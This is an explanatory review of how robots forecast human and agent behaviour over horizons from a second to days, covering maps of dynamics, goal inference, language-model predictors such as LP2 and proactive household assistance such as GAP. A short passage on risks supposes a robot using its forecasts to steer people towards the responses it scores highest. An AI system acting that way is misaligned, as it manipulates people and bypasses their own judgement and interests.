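# Predicting what people and other agents will do over long horizons, for safe human–robot interaction

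## What a robot has to foresee, and how far ahead

In robotics, behaviour prediction means estimating what the people and machines around a robot will do next, early enough for the robot to act on the estimate. Self-driving cars need it for pedestrians and other traffic, delivery robots for people in hospital corridors, and factory arms for the worker across the bench.

A robot can also manage without forecasts, by stopping whenever somebody comes close. ISO 13482, the 2014 safety standard for personal care robots, takes roughly this approach, as Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction*, a survey of more than 200 methods. The standard suggests using sensors to trigger a protective stop when a person is near, and controlling speed and force at close range, but it does not propose predicting where the person is going. A robot that follows this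 rule in a busy ward spends much of its day standing still, and a heavy or fast robot may not be able to stop in time. Forecasting is meant to let the robot keep moving while staying out of people's way.

### What a forecast contains

A forecast of behaviour is a probability distribution over futures, not one path. Suppose a woman walking towards a T-junction has a 60% chance of turning left and a 40% chance of turning right. The average of her two paths runs into the wall, and a robot that planned around the average would be unprepared for either turn.

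Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, write the problem like this:

$$p(\hat{s}_{t+1,\,t+T_f}) = f(o_{t-T_h,\,t})$$

Here *o* is what the robot has observed over the last *T_h* seconds, such as the person's recent positions and the layout of the room, and *ŝ* is what the person may do over the next *T_f* seconds. The predictor, *f*, is the model that turns observations into a forecast, and *T_f* is called the prediction horizon.

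The forecast is usually a trajectory, a sequence of positions with the times at which the person reaches them. Rudenko and colleagues use "path" to mean the positions without the times. The times matter for safety because two people whose paths cross collide only if they reach the crossing at the same time. For someone working beside a robot arm, each position is a pose of the whole upper body.

A policy is the rule by which a robot, person or other agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. For example, a robot's policy might be to halve its speed whenever there is more than a 5% chance that someone will come within a metre of it in the next two seconds. People have policies too, though nobody can write them down, and most predictors rely on an assumption about them. Rudenko and colleagues explicitly assume that a person is heading for some goal and pursues it in a sensible,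 non-erratic way. They note that without this assumption the problem would be much harder or even ill-posed. The assumption does not reliably hold for toddlers or for people who have just tripped.

Some systems discard most of the predicted distribution before using it. Burns, Khanum and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information*, generated 16 possible trajectories for each moment and averaged them into one. This reasonably avoided the common practice of scoring a predictor by the best of its many guesses, which overstates how well it would work in service, where a robot cannot tell which guess is best. But a single averaged trajectory cannot show that a person might take one of several distinct paths.

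### From one second to several months

How far ahead a robot has to look depends first on what the person is doing.

Arm movements take about a second. Liu, Lin and Cui (2026), in *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration*, forecast the positions of a person's joints up to one second ahead while the person cooks or does assembly work next to a robot arm. A typical question at this scale is whether the worker is reaching for the screwdriver that the gripper is about to pick up. *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) concludes that noisy sensor input can delay recognizing what the person intends, so the robot has to act conservatively until the estimate settles.

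In *Long-Term Human Motion Prediction Using Spatio-Temporal Maps of Dynamics*, Zhu, Rudenko and colleagues (2025) call predictions of walking short-term if they cover 1–2 s, long-term if they cover up to 20 s, and extended long-term beyond that. A short-term forecast is enough to avoid a person who has just stepped out of a doorway. Rudenko and colleagues estimate that planning a route or a task around people requires a forecast of 15–20 s. Such a forecast has to keep several possibilities open. Collision avoidance needs very fast computation for everyone nearby, and in the simplest case a straight-line projection is enough. Route planning allows slightly slower computation but needs a map and some idea of where each person is heading.

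Traffic forecasts run to several seconds. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) associates horizons of up to two seconds with sudden events such as hard braking, and longer ones with merging and route planning. These horizons are shorter than those for walking, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 28 m in two seconds, a distance that takes a pedestrian twenty seconds at 1.4 m/s.

Household tasks last from minutes to hours, and on that timescale a robot needs to predict what a person will do rather than their exact trajectory. If someone has taken out flour and eggs, for example, a useful prediction is that they will want the oven in a quarter of an hour.

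Habits and repeated encounters develop over days to months. For example, a resident fetches the post at eight every weekday, or a night porter gets used to the robot and stops stepping aside for it. Zhu and colleagues studied patterns near this timescale, though in crowds and not individuals. Because the flow of people through a Japanese shopping centre changes from hour to hour, they built a separate map of walking speeds and directions for each interval of the day. They made the maps from one day of recordings and tested them on nine other days. The time-specific maps gave better forecasts than one map for the whole day, so at least some of the pattern carried over between days.

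Predictions on slower timescales help with those on faster ones. Knowing that a resident makes tea at four narrows down which door she is walking towards, and knowing the door narrows down her next few steps. *Scene-aware Prediction of Diverse Human Movement Goals* (2026) uses the same idea, proposing likely destinations as a starting point for long-term forecasts of movement.

Papers use terms such as "long-term" for different time scales, so the only safe way to compare them is by the number of seconds. In *Gaussian-Mixture Latent Flow for Stochastic 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026), which predicts body poses, "long-term" begins at 560 milliseconds. In *Minds on the Move* (2025), which covers driving, it begins after 2 s, and the tests go up to 5 s. Zhu and colleagues test up to 60 s, and in their results they call 10 s short-term, which contradicts their own definition. *EgoNeMo* (2026)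 applies "extreme long-horizon" to forecasts of about 32 s and puts them outside the scope of social navigation, meaning a robot's ordinary movement among people.

The prediction horizon often comes from the data. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (2026) states that its 2.4 s horizon, 12 steps at five per second, is a modelling choice and not a safety threshold. The standard horizon for ETH and UCY, two widely used sets of pedestrian recordings, is 4.8 s, also 12 steps but at 2.5 per second. Zhu and colleagues set their maximum horizons at the 90th percentile of the track lengths in their data. The large driving benchmarks use 6 s (Argoverse 2 and nuScenes) or 8 s (Waymo). These horizons are reasonable for comparing predictors, but any of them may be too short for a particular robot in a particular building.

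### Setting the horizon from the decision: a corridor

Suppose a robot and a person enter opposite ends of a 40 m corridor at the same time, and the corridor is too narrow for them to pass each other. The robot moves at 1 m/s and the person walks at 1.4 m/s. The gap closes at 2.4 m/s, so they would meet after about 17 s, 16.7 m from the robot's end. The only side passage is 12 m from the robot's end.

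With a 2 s forecast, the meeting falls inside the horizon only when the gap has shrunk to 4.8 m. By then the robot is already 2.7 m beyond the passage. It can stop and block the way, or reverse towards the passage with somebody walking at it. Longer horizons change what is possible:

| Horizon | Gap when the meeting first falls inside the forecast | Robot's position at that moment |
|---|---|---|
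| 2 s | 4.8 m | 2.7 m past the passage |
| 5 s | 12 m | 0.3 m short of the passage |
| 8 s | 19.2 m | 3.3 m short of the passage |
| 10 s | 24 m | 5.3 m short of the passage |

The minimum horizon is the time the robot would take to travel from the passage to the meeting point, here 4.7 s. A 5 s forecast therefore allows the robot to turn off with only a third of a second to spare, and a real machine would need more than that for computing and steering. A slower walker raises the minimum. If the person walks at only 1 m/s, the meeting point moves to 20 m from the robot's end and the minimum horizon rises to 8 s. The robot also needs sensors with enough range, since a 10 s forecast requires detecting a walking person 24 m away.

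All of this assumes the person keeps walking. If they go into an office halfway along, the robot has made an unnecessary detour, and the further ahead it forecasts, the more often this will happen.

### Why error grows with the horizon

Forecast error grows partly because small errors accumulate over time. A 5° error in a walker's estimated heading puts the forecast 0.24 m to one side after 2 s and 2.4 m to one side after 20 s, which may well be in the next room. Even within one second, on recordings of people in a kitchen with a robot arm, Liu and colleagues report that average joint error rises from 5.5 mm at 0.1 s ahead to 46.7 mm at 1 s.

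People also vary at random. Burns and colleagues had nine women carry out simple errands in university buildings, such as opening a fridge or turning on a sink. Eight of them did the same errands along the same route, but their paths still deviated from their average path by 0.17 m after the researchers removed differences in pace. This variation would remain even if a predictor were given the exact route.

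A robot also has to foresee which goal a person will choose. Three junctions with two exits each give eight possible routes, and a forecast that picks the wrong one puts the person in a different part of the building. To find out how much of the error came from not knowing the goal, Burns and colleagues gave their model the position of the person's next task, which no robot in service would have. Error fell by 30% when people were turning and by 68% when they were slowing down. This is strong evidence that not knowing people's intentions limits indoor forecasts at 5 s more than poor modelling of how bodies move does.

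Stops and starts are harder to predict, since there may be no sign of them beforehand. In the same experiment, the moment a person set off remained the hardest thing to forecast even when the model was given both the goal and a shortest route to it. The researchers doubt that cameras alone can solve this and suggest that sensors for muscle activity might help. The problem occurs mostly indoors. An earlier study they cite classed 83% of outdoor strides as steady in speed and direction, against 51% indoors. Zhu and colleagues found a related problem in a university hall in Edinburgh, where people slowed down or stopped at the end of their walk but the map-based forecasts predicted that they would continue at normal speed.

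The last source of error is the robot itself. Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which the forecast influences what the robot does, the robot's action influences the people nearby, and their response changes what its sensors pick up at the next step. If the person in the corridor notices the robot and waits in a doorway, the robot's presence has made the forecast of a meeting wrong. The robot and the people around it have little time to react to each other in one second, but they can do so several times in twenty.

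Training a model to predict the far future can make its near-future predictions worse. *Human Motion Prediction via Continual Prior Compensation* (2026) compared body-movement models trained only on the near future with models trained on the near and far future together. The near-only models predicted the near future better, apparently because the large, irreducible errors in far-future predictions dominated the joint training. Training on the near future first and then on both gave better far-future predictions than joint training from the start. This is a reason not to train one model in a single stage to predict everything from the next half-second to the next minute. Most driving predictors still work at a single horizon, according to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, although some recent ones combine a short-range forecast with a long-range one.

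### The decisions that depend on a forecast

The right horizon is the shortest one that leaves time for the decision at hand. Stopping or slowing down requires a second or two of foresight, plus braking time. Choosing a route requires roughly five to twenty seconds in a building like the one above. Scheduling, such as planning to mop the corridor after the morning rush, requires hours or days. So does much proactive assistance, which is help that a robot gives based on a forecast without being asked, such as bringing a walking frame shortly before its owner usually gets up. Palmieri, Rudenko and colleagues (2021), in *Guest Editorial*, add that planning with predictions can also help robots move more smoothly and in ways that people find easier to interpret.

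Mistakes do not cost the same across these decisions. A missed stop can injure someone, while a needless detour wastes half a minute.

Better forecasts also carry two risks. The first is manipulation. A robot that can predict how a person will respond to each of its actions can choose the action that leads to the response it scores highest, and this may become manipulation if the influence bypasses the person's own judgement or works against their interests. The second risk is overreliance. After the robot has turned aside in time on a hundred mornings, the person in the corridor may stop watching for it.

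## Forecasting where people will walk over the next minute

In a minute, a person in a shopping centre can walk more than 80 m, turn several corners and stop at a shop window. Rudenko and colleagues sort the methods for forecasting such walks into three families. Physics-based methods use an equation to project the person's current motion forward. Pattern-based methods learn from recordings how people tend to move. Planning-based methods start with the person's possible destinations and work out how they would get there.

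### Physics-based methods

The simplest predictor is the constant velocity model, which assumes that the person will keep walking at their present speed in their present direction. For a person at position *p* with velocity *v*, the forecast for *T* seconds ahead is

$$\hat{p}(T) = p + vT$$

A robot can run a constant velocity model from a second or so of tracking, with no map and no training data. Over a few seconds, the model is hard to beat. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Schöller and others in which it outperformed leading neural networks at 4.8 s. One likely reason is that most people keep walking for the next few seconds, especially outdoors. Neural networks have improved since then. The survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts predictors built on large language models at the top of the ETH and UCY pedestrian benchmark,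 though it scores each by the best of 20 predictions.

Other physics-based methods account for more of the factors that affect motion. Rudenko and colleagues describe a cyclist model that includes the rider's driving force, the slope, and rolling and air resistance, and that gave more accurate forecasts than constant velocity up to 2.5 s ahead. The social force model, which Helbing and Molnar published in 1995, treats a walker as a particle attracted to a goal and repelled by other people and obstacles. A robot can use it to predict that two people on a collision course will each veer a little, but the robot needs to know where everyone is and guess where each person is going. A predictor can also run several simple models side by side. One cyclist predictor in the survey considers riding straight on and turning 45° or 90° to either side, and rules out any option that leaves the road.

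Physics-based methods suit collision avoidance over the next second or two, and a robot on its first day in a building may have few alternatives. They are a poor choice for a whole minute because a 60 s constant velocity forecast at 1.4 m/s is a straight line 84 m long, which would pass through a wall in most buildings.

### Pattern-based methods and maps of dynamics

A pattern-based method needs recordings of people walking, preferably in the building where it will be used. Some of these methods group complete walks into typical routes and match each new person to a group. Complete walks are hard to collect because a robot's sensors rarely follow anyone from start to finish in a cluttered space. Other methods learn only how people move next from where they are, and apply this repeatedly to predict further ahead. Maps of dynamics and many neural networks work this way.

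A map of dynamics stores, for each place, the speeds and directions in which people have moved there. Zhu and colleagues mainly use a map with a point every metre, each holding a joint probability distribution over speed and direction. The distribution can have several peaks. At a junction, one might represent people hurrying to the station and another people strolling to the food court. Fragments of walks are enough to build such a map, since each observation counts only towards the place where it occurred.

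To forecast one person's path, the method works in steps of one second:

1. Estimate the person's present speed and heading from the last 3 s of tracking, giving the most weight to the latest positions.
2. Move the person forward by one second at that speed and heading.
3. Look up the map within 1 m of the new position. If there are several points in range, take the one where people were moving most often, and draw a speed and heading at random from its distribution.
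4. Blend the drawn velocity with the person's own.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the horizon, or until the path reaches a place where the map has no data.

The blending works as follows for the heading, and speeds blend by the same rule:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + (\theta_s - \theta_{t-1})\,K(\theta_s - \theta_{t-1}), \qquad K(x) = e^{-\lambda x^2}$$

Here θ_{t−1} is the person's heading one second earlier and θ_s is the heading drawn from the map. *K*, the kernel, is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the two headings move apart. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 1. (They write it as β, a letter with a different meaning further on.)

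Suppose a woman is walking at 1.4 m/s, and the velocity drawn from the map is 1.0 m/s, 30° (0.52 radians) to her left. The weight is then 0.76, so the forecast turns her 23° to the left and slows her to 1.06 m/s. If the drawn heading is instead directly behind her, because nearly everyone at that spot walks the other way, the weight falls to about 0.00005 and the forecast keeps her heading almost unchanged. So the forecast shifts towards the crowd's motion when she is already going roughly that way, and otherwise stays close to constant velocity. A larger λ moves all forecasts closer to constant velocity. Zhu and colleagues found that smaller values worked better as the horizon grew.

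The same rule limits how sharply a forecast path can turn. With λ at 1, the heading can change by at most about 25° in one step, so the path needs at least four seconds to get round a right-angled corner, which is longer than most people take.

Because step 3 is random, each run gives a different path. Zhu and colleagues run the method five times and rank the paths by multiplying together the likelihoods of each path's draws under the map's distribution. They take the path with the highest product as the most probable. This ranking improved accuracy, and by more at longer horizons. Paths probably rank higher if they pass through places where everybody moves alike, since a narrow distribution gives each draw a higher likelihood.

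The method needs little computing power or storage. A 60 s forecast took 0.11 s on a laptop without a graphics processor, and each hour's map took up about 152 kB. But at that speed, a robot with thirty people in view would need more than three seconds to refresh all their forecasts one after another.

### How well the maps did

Zhu and colleagues tested forecasts of up to 60 s in ATC, the Japanese shopping centre, and of up to 20 s in the Edinburgh university hall. They compared the maps with a constant-velocity model and several neural networks, including Trajectron++ (a graph-based network), TUTR (a transformer) and MID (a diffusion model). Each cell in the table gives the average displacement error, which is the distance in metres between forecast and actual position averaged over the horizon, followed by the final displacement error, which is that distance at the end of the horizon.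 Both figures are averaged over many forecasts, so they can be low even when a few forecasts are dangerously wrong.

| Predictor | ATC, 60 s (average / final, m) | Edinburgh, 20 s (average / final, m) |
|---|---|---|
| Map of dynamics, separate for each time of day | 5.3 / 11.2 | 3.0 / 5.8 |
| Map of dynamics, one for the whole day | 5.6 / 11.7 | 3.1 / 5.8 |
| Trajectron++ | 11.8 / 27.4 | 3.8 / 4.9 |
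| TUTR | 12.1 / 26.7 | 3.4 / 4.4 |
| MID | 21.1 / 44.4 | 5.6 / 7.0 |
| Constant velocity | 16.2 / 35.1 | 7.9 / 17.1 |

In the shopping centre, the maps cut the error of the better neural networks by more than half. Nearly all of this gain came from having a map at all. Splitting the map by time of day reduced the average error by only a further 4%. (MID's figures are somewhat harsh, because it does not rank its guesses and the researchers had to average their errors.)

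Much of the difference comes from walls. Neither kind of predictor had a floor plan, and over 60 s the neural networks predicted paths that went straight through walls. The maps don't show walls either, but they contain no recorded motion through walls for a prediction to follow.

A forecast with an error of 11 m is far too inaccurate for avoiding a collision, but it may be good enough to show a robot which corridor is about to fill up. Errors also vary widely, so a robot should not treat 11 m as a safety margin. In a later test in the same shopping centre, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *NeMo-map*, measured a mean final error of 11.5 m for a predictor of this kind, with a standard deviation of 10.2 m.

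The maps lose their advantage at shorter horizons: the neural networks were slightly better at 10 s in the shopping centre and at 5 s in Edinburgh. A robot that needs only 8 or 10 s of warning, like the one in the corridor, would gain little from a map of dynamics unless people in that corridor tend to turn off at particular points.

In Edinburgh, the neural networks did better than the maps because some people stopped at the end of their walk, and the networks had learned to slow their forecasts down. TUTR's final error was 4.4 m, against 5.8 m for the best map. The maps can represent stopping only where people stop regularly, such as at a bench. A robot in that hall would meet more standing people than the test included, because the researchers removed walks that started and ended beside the lifts, assuming those people were probably waiting. The halving of error was therefore found in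 only one building, a large one where people walk a long way without stopping.

NeMo-map, a successor to the grid map, addresses some of its other weaknesses by replacing the grid with a small neural network. The network takes any position and time of day and returns a distribution over speed and direction, so its output doesn't jump at the edge of a grid cell or when the hour changes. Zhu and colleagues trained it on one day of data from the shopping centre and tested it on three others. Training took 19 minutes, compared with about 30 hours to build the older grid maps from the same data. NeMo-map also outperformed the other map-based predictors at 60 s, but it still can't handle sudden changes. If somebody puts a barrier across the main aisle, it will keep predicting that people walk through the barrier until new observations arrive.

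Using one map for everyone can also be misleading. *Trajectory prediction for heterogeneous agents* (2025) shows places where a shared map blended the motion of pedestrians and cyclists, sometimes into an intermediate speed and direction. Separate maps for each class kept their motion distinct. A hospital robot might need one map for visitors and another for porters pushing beds.

A map of dynamics is a good choice for a robot that stays in one busy building where people mostly walk through. A neural network is probably better for horizons of up to about 10 s, or where people often stop, if there is enough data to train it.

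### Planning-based methods and goal inference

Planning-based methods need a floor plan, a list of possible destinations, and a measure of how good a route is. In forward planning, the designer chooses the measure, such as the route's length. In inverse planning, the software estimates it from recordings, which might show that people will walk further to stay on a pavement. Because the routes come from the floor plan, the forecasts can change as soon as a new barrier appears on the robot's map. These methods suit places with a few clear destinations, few recordings, or a layout that often changes.

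The robot cannot see where a person wants to go, so it has to infer the goal from the person's movements. A common tool for this is the noisy-rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which a person usually, but not always, takes the action that best serves their goal:

$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)$$

Here *s* is the person's situation, *a* is an action such as a step to the left, and *g* is a goal. The value Q_g(s,a) scores how good the action is for someone who has that goal. The number β sets how reliably people pick the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always choose the best action. Bayes' rule then turns an observed action into an estimate of the goal:

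$$P(g \mid s, a) \propto P(a \mid s, g)\,P(g)$$

Suppose a man stands midway between door A and door B, and a step towards the door he wants scores one unit more than a step towards the other. Let β be 1. If he wants door A, he steps towards it with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. If he wants door B, he steps towards A with probability 27%. The robot starts with even odds and sees him take one step towards A. The probability that he wants A is now

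$$\frac{0.73 \times 0.5}{0.73 \times 0.5 + 0.27 \times 0.5} = 0.73$$

Each further step towards A multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so the estimate reaches 88% after two steps and 95% after three. A step back towards B cancels one step towards A.

His next step is harder to predict than his goal. After a first step towards A, the probability that he steps towards A again is 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or 61%, because he may want B, and he may step away from whichever goal he has.

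The forecast also depends on how often people choose each door. If four out of five people use door B at that time of day, one step towards A raises the probability of A only from 20% to 40%. Recordings of past walks can supply these starting odds, which is a reason to combine planning with learned patterns.

The choice of β matters just as much. With β = 0.2, the first step moves the estimate from 50% to 55%, while with β = 3 it moves it to 95%. If β is too high, a single stray step can make the robot's estimate nearly certain. Some systems estimate β as they observe the person instead of fixing it in advance.

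A more serious problem arises when the person's goal is missing from the list. Say the man is walking to a noticeboard on the way to door A. The robot has only the two doors on its list, so after three steps it gives door A a probability of 95%, but he stops at the noticeboard. Adding an "anywhere else" option helps, though it makes every forecast less specific.

### LP2: forecasting from what people do with objects

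A home contains many possible goals, and a person may visit several of them within a minute. *Long-Term Human Trajectory Prediction using 3D Dynamic Scene Graphs* (Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone, 2024) presents a system called LP2 for this situation. In its data, people spent most of the 60 forecast seconds using objects rather than walking between them, with an average of 44 seconds in an office and 51 in a home. Assuming constant velocity or using a map of walking speeds is not much help in forecasting these periods, such as when someone is washing up.

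LP2 starts from a scene graph, a structured description of the building's rooms, the objects in each, and the walkable space between them. It turns this into ordinary sentences, adds what the person has done so far, such as washing their hands at the sink for 12 s, and sends the text to a large language model, GPT-4-turbo. The language model returns six likely next interactions, each with a probability and a duration. For each type of object in these predictions, such as a chair, LP2 takes the three nearest examples and gives closer ones more weight. It then prompts the language model again to predict what would follow each of these. Two rounds produce up to (6 × 3)², or 324, possible sequences.

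The average error over the minute, measured on the best of five paths, was 5.3 m when the language model had to name only a type of object, such as a chair. It rose to 9.0 m when the model had to name the particular object.

The next stage turns the sequences into positions over time. The software joins the objects by shortest paths and treats the person's progress as a continuous-time Markov chain. This is a model of something that jumps between states at random moments, where the chance of each jump depends only on the present state. The states here are being at an object or being on the way to one. If *P(0)* holds the starting probabilities of all the states, then after *t* seconds they are

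$$P(t) = e^{Qt}\,P(0)$$

The matrix *Q* contains the jump rates. The rate of leaving an object is one divided by the expected duration of the interaction, and the rate of moving along a path is walking speed divided by distance.

For example, suppose a woman at a sink will stay there for an expected 12 s, then go to the fridge with 70% probability or the sofa with 30%. The probability that she is still at the sink after 12 s is 1/e, or 37%. The remaining 63% consists of a 44% probability that she is at the fridge or walking to it, and a 19% probability that she is at the sofa or walking to it. Spreading each probability over a small area around its location gives a map of where she may be at any moment.

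The chain has no memory, so her expected remaining time at the sink is always 12 s, however long she has already been there. Real tasks do not work like this. The chain still did better than assuming fixed durations, mainly because it assigned better probabilities. The error of the best path hardly changed.

Gorlo and colleagues compared LP2 with other predictors that, like LP2, had not been trained on their data. Over 60 s, LP2's best-of-20 displacement error was 26.5% lower than the best competitor's, and its negative log-likelihood was 54% lower. Negative log-likelihood falls when a forecast puts more probability on where the person actually goes. A random walk was among the stronger competitors because people doing chores tend to stay near where they started.

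LP2's advantage is smaller when the other predictors are fine-tuned on part of the dataset. In the office, fine-tuned Trajectron++ did better than LP2 between 30 and 60 s ahead, where the error for the best of five paths was 6.9 m against LP2's 7.7 m. LP2 was still more accurate in the home. Over the first 10 s in the office, even a constant-velocity model beat LP2 (2.7 m against 3.0 m). The case for LP2 is therefore strongest when a robot is new to a home and has to predict more than 10 s ahead.

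But the evidence is thin. The dataset has only 76 trajectories, from one simulated office and one simulated home. Crowd workers looked at pictures of the rooms and imagined what somebody would do there, and a simulator then produced the walking. A language model trained on people's writing may well be better at guessing what people imagine doing than what they do. LP2 also received perfect information about the building and the person's past actions, and only one person was ever present. LP2 cannot handle activities like pacing up and down a corridor or sweeping a floor, because it ties each activity to a single point.

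The method also doesn't extend easily beyond a minute. After about 70 s in the home and 93 s in the office, most of the probability had accumulated on the last objects in the sequences. From then on, the output was only a guess about which objects people generally use.

### Successors that use images

Panchal, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing is Believing (and Predicting)* that LP2 takes no images, so another system has to recognize what the person is doing. Newer work uses multimodal models, which accept images as well as text.

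Liu, Lerch and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Human Behavior Prediction Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave off-the-shelf models a view of a room and a record of the last few seconds, and asked what the person would be doing 3 s later. The models answered with labels such as "sit on sofa", not positions. The best set-up scored 66.1% for exact labels, but a program that always repeated the current label would have scored at least 52.6%, because the label did not change in that share of the test sequences.

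Panchal and colleagues fine-tuned a multimodal model and added a scene graph to forecast several people at once, again 3 s ahead. Accuracy fell from 0.53 with one person in the room to 0.39 with two and 0.32 with three. In a separate test with GPT-4o and three people in a kitchen, adding the scene graph raised accuracy from 0.11 to 0.18. Both studies used models from 2024, so current models would probably do better, but forecasts 3 s ahead provide little evidence about the rest of the minute.

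Running a large model for every person in view is also slow. Gorlo and colleagues hoped to reduce LP2's running time to a few seconds per forecast. *Yggdrasil* (Akhavan, Bartoli and colleagues, 2026) introduced faster software for storing and searching scene graphs. Connecting it to LP2 and two other systems cut the time they spent on their scene graphs by up to 99%, though LP2's language model still takes time to run.

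A more thorough solution is to use the language model only during training. *SGIP* (Soon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used one model to describe what people in recorded scenes were trying to do, for example "take some rest", and a second to score how well each object in the room fitted that intention. It combined these scores with geometric ones, such as whether the person was facing the object. A small network then learned to reproduce the combined scores from only the person's movement and the shape of the room. This network chose the right target 76% of the time, versus 41% without this training. Its average path error on a set of real indoor recordings was 0.55 m, versus 0.64 m for the best comparable method. It ran 7.5 times a second on one graphics card.

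In the same experiments, Soon and colleagues tested averaging over possible futures by blending the three most likely targets into one, which raised the path error from 0.55 m to 0.72 m. Forecasting a separate path for each target worked much better. The system is weaker in crowded rooms because it treats other people as fixed objects.

*HINT-Plan* (Liu, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) uses a multimodal model to infer only the person's goal, rather than their exact actions. The rationale is that many sequences of actions lead to the same goal, so the goal is easier to get right from a partial view. A planner then works out one plausible way for the person to reach that goal and fits the robot's own task around it. In simulated homes, the joint plans succeeded in 69.7% of all trials and in 99.6% of those where the system had correctly identified both the person's goal and the robot's, so almost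 all of the failures began with a wrong goal.

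## Forecasting tasks and habits over hours and days

Over an hour or a day, a robot forecasts a person's goals, such as making breakfast or washing up, instead of their positions. For each goal, it predicts the actions that usually serve it and when each is likely to happen. The timing matters as much as the actions. If the robot brings milk an hour early, the milk gets warm, and if the person has already fetched some, the extra milk is in the way.

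Habits make it possible to forecast tasks hours or days ahead. After observing three weeks of mornings, a robot might predict that somebody will want coffee at 08:00, even if nothing in the kitchen at 07:55 suggests it. The robot usually learns from a log of objects changing place, with lines like "08:20, milk, fridge to table", so it doesn't have to track the person's body.

The effects of a wrong prediction last longer at this scale. When a robot slows down for someone who then turns the other way, the effect is over in seconds, but if it lays the table for a breakfast that nobody eats, somebody has to clear it.

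### Three levels of help, and a way to measure it

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, sort robot assistance into three levels according to what the robot knows:

- At the reactive level, the robot knows both the person's goal and their policy for reaching it. A production line with a fixed order of work is like this.
- At the collaborative level, the robot knows the goal but has to work out the person's way of reaching it. Two people assembling the same chair may attach the legs in a different order.
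- At the unprompted level, the robot knows neither. It has to decide what needs doing from past behaviour and the present state of the home.

A robot fully spares people the work of giving instructions only when it helps without being asked. This kind of help is also the hardest to get right, because if the robot guesses the person's goal wrong, everything it does next can be useless.

To measure the benefit, Patel and Chernova compare what happens with the robot to what the person would have done alone:

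$$\text{benefit} = \Delta V - \Delta C$$

Here ΔV is the change in the total value of completed goals, and ΔC is the change in total effort. Effort includes the robot's own wear and battery charge, which most researchers count as zero. A robot can reduce effort by laying the table for a meal that someone was going to eat anyway. It can add value by watering plants that would otherwise have dried out, or by freeing enough time for the person to do something else they care about. If it puts the cereal bowl in the wrong cupboard, the search for it counts as extra effort.

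A robot does not score well on this measure just by being busy. A robot that fetches twenty objects nobody wanted may have done harm even if it handled all of them perfectly. The measure is hard to apply because nobody can observe the day that would have happened without the robot. Researchers can run that day in a simulation, but in a real home they would have to compare days with and without the robot, and people's days differ for many other reasons.

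### How GAP works

Earlier methods for unprompted help mostly took one of two approaches. Some infer a goal from what the person is doing now, much as in the two-door example, and then plan towards it. They need a ready-made list of goals, and they cannot help with a task until the person has begun it. Other methods learn from past routines which objects the person will move next, and the robot makes those moves itself. They can work hours ahead, but they ignore what the moves are for. Patel and Chernova's system, GAP (short for grounding, anticipation and planning), combines the two approaches:

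1. A large language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each day's log of object moves, divides it into episodes and names the goal of each, for example "cereal_or_oatmeal_breakfast". It reuses old names where they fit, merges duplicates and can leave stray moves unlabelled.
2. For each goal, the software builds a task graph. Each node is the movement of one object to one place, and each link carries the probability that one movement follows another.
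3. A particle filter infers the current goal. It keeps 1,000 guesses, called particles, about which goals the person is pursuing (up to three at once) and how far along each one is. Whenever the person moves something, guesses that explain the move gain weight, and from time to time the filter replaces the poor guesses with copies of good ones.
4. A small transformer, trained on the order and timing of past goals, predicts which goal will come next and when it will start.
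5. A planner lists the moves that would help, drops those with a confidence below 0.1, and scores the rest. A move scores well if the steps before it are complete, if it is due soon, and if the person has tended to accept it in the past.

Suppose a bowl goes from the cupboard to the table at 08:10. Most particles now have a cereal or oatmeal breakfast as the goal, and in the task graph for that goal, milk follows about ten minutes later. If the person has usually left the milk where the robot put it, the robot fetches the milk.

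The planner also learns how early to act. Each kind of move starts with a lead time of 30 minutes, which grows by 1.7 minutes when the person accepts the move and shrinks by 3.3 minutes when they reverse it. The lead time settles where the person reverses about one move in three. That rate may be tolerable for bowls and spoons, but it would be too high for anything that can spill, spoil or break. Although GAP learns from weeks of behaviour, it prepares for new goals no more than an hour ahead and does not forecast days into the future.

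### Good scores on recordings, bad help in the home

Patel and Chernova tested GAP in a household simulator, using several weeks of routines for three simulated households. The routines come from HOMER+, a dataset built from crowdsourced descriptions of daily life. The test was closed-loop, meaning the robot acted and the person responded.

GPT-4o mini also simulated the resident. When the robot moved an object in a way that did not match the resident's plans, the language model was given the day's events so far and the plans for the next two hours. It chose whether to leave the object, put it back, or carry it to where the resident would need it. In a separate run, a scripted resident kept to the recorded plan and collected objects from wherever the robot had left them. For the first five days, the robot only watched, and every system retrained every five days.

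In the table, "net saved" is the share of the resident's usual moves that the robot made unnecessary, minus the extra moves needed to undo its mistakes. "Disrupted" is the share of moves that the resident still had to make from the wrong starting place. F1 combines the share of the robot's moves that were right with the share of the resident's moves that the robot took over, with 1 as a perfect score. The oracle is a hypothetical robot that knows every future move and acts one time step ahead.

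| Method | F1 on recordings | F1, LLM resident | Net saved, LLM resident | Disrupted, LLM resident | Net saved, scripted resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Language model alone | – | 0.076 | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% |
| GAP | – | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% |
| Oracle | – | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% |

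STREAK and SLaTe-PRO, which is Patel and Chernova's own earlier work, both predict moves directly from routine. Both seemed to work well on recordings, but with a resident who reacted, SLaTe-PRO saved almost no moves, and STREAK added 1.6 moves for every move in the resident's normal day.

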